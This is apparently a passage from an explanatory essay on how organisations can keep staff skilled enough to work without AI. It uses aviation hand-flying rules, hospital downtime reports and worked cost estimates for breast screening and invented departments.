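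An organisation could also keep a reserve of staff who never use AI. In Lambiotte's example, a unit of skill held by a non-user had about three times as much influence on the population's return as one held by a user. A reserve also protects the supply of teachers. The profession that had shrunk from 20 experts to two would have taken 12 years to rebuild. With five experts left, it would take six, since five could train another five in three years and those ten could train ten more in the next three.

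The choice between a reserve and a rota depends on how much warning the organisation expects before it loses its AI. A hospital that might lose its AI overnight would want all its radiologists in reasonable practice, because two experts could not read everyone's scans. If it expected years of warning, a few excellent radiologists who could teach the others might be worth more. A small reserve is also fragile, because two radiologists can resign in the same month and managers looking for savings may question employing people to do work that the software does faster.

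### Pilots and hospital staff

Aviation has been trying to preserve unaided skill for longer than most industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert in 2013 that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, and another in 2017. Park and colleagues describe these alerts as "effectively implementing a mandatory practice policy", but the alerts only make recommendations. Airlines also have limited opportunity to follow them, because the rules generally call for an automatic system to hold the aircraft's height at the altitudes where most jets cruise. Pilots therefore mostly fly by hand after take-off and before landing.

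There is little evidence of how much the alerts achieved. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not in a good position to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that figure, nobody could tell whether the first alert had changed anything, let alone improved pilots' flying.

The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in 2013 shows the risks of both practising manual flying and neglecting it. The crew let the aircraft get too low and slow during a visual approach to San Francisco in good weather, and three people died. American investigators found that the airline's emphasis on automation had given its pilots few chances to fly by hand, and recommended more manual flying in training and in service. But practising in service is dangerous because pilots may discover how much skill they have lost only during an approach with passengers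 on board.

Simulators avoid this danger. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train their pilots in manual skills such as slow flight and recovery from a stall. When the FAA announced the wider set of training rules in 2013, it estimated they would cost $274 million to $354 million and bring benefits of $689 million. These forecasts covered much more than hand-flying, but they suggest regular practice is affordable in an industry where one accident can kill hundreds of people.

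Hospitals prepare for computer failures, called downtime, with paper forms, written procedures and sometimes drills, but a written plan is not enough. *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 safety reports from a group of American hospitals. In 46% of them, staff had not followed the downtime procedures or there were none. Only 28% recorded that staff had carried out the procedures successfully. Staff are more likely to file a report when something goes wrong, so these figures probably make hospitals look less prepared than they were. Still, they show that some hospitals found the gaps in their plans only when patients were already at risk.

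A downtime drill usually tests whether staff can get through a few hours without computers. A drill for withdrawing from AI would have to last longer, perhaps several weeks in one department at a time. It would show how quickly people regained their skill, which tasks they could no longer do, and what practical obstacles they faced, such as a booking system that allows too little time per patient. The organisation could then estimate its own return threshold instead of relying on one taken from a model.

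### What practice costs

Practising without AI is hardest to justify where AI is better and mistakes hurt people. Suppose a breast-screening programme sees 50,000 women a year, and its radiologists find cancer in five of every 1,000 without AI. If they found 29% more cancers with AI, as in the Swedish trial, they would find about 72 more a year. If they worked without AI one day in five, they would miss 14 or 15 of these. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, but few patients would agree to have their scan read on a day without AI.

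The programme could avoid this by having radiologists read a fifth of the scans unaided before they see the AI's result. Patients would still benefit from the AI. If each reading takes a minute, the extra 10,000 readings would take 167 hours, or just under five weeks of one radiologist's time. The radiologists might be careless if they know the AI will catch their mistakes, so the programme would need to record their unaided answers and tell them how they did.

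This method suits work that someone can do twice, such as reading a scan, translating a contract or deciding a claim. It doesn't suit a colonoscopy, where the doctor has one chance to look. But practising without AI may do little harm there, because Pedersen and colleagues found that experienced doctors at three Norwegian clinics detected no more growths with AI than without it.

The two invented departments described earlier give a rough idea of how much work practice could save. Department B would lose 1.2 years of expert work by returning to unaided work, while department A, which had kept most of its skill, would lose only 0.025 of a year. If practice could keep a department in A's position, it would save nearly 1.2 years of work each time the department had to withdraw. Practice that took 2% of each year's work would save more than it used if the department expected to withdraw more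 often than about once every 60 years. Working unaided one day in five, which is estimated to lose 13% of a year's work, would save more than it used only if the department expected to withdraw more often than once every nine years.

Keeping staff in practice is therefore worthwhile even if withdrawal is unlikely, as long as it is cheap. If it is expensive, only a definite threat justifies it. The calculation leaves out harm to patients or claimants during a badly managed withdrawal, which would justify spending more. It also treats all skills alike. A ministry that could not afford to keep 125 caseworkers in practice could start with the four or five it needs to check the AI, because without them it would not know whether it needed the rest.
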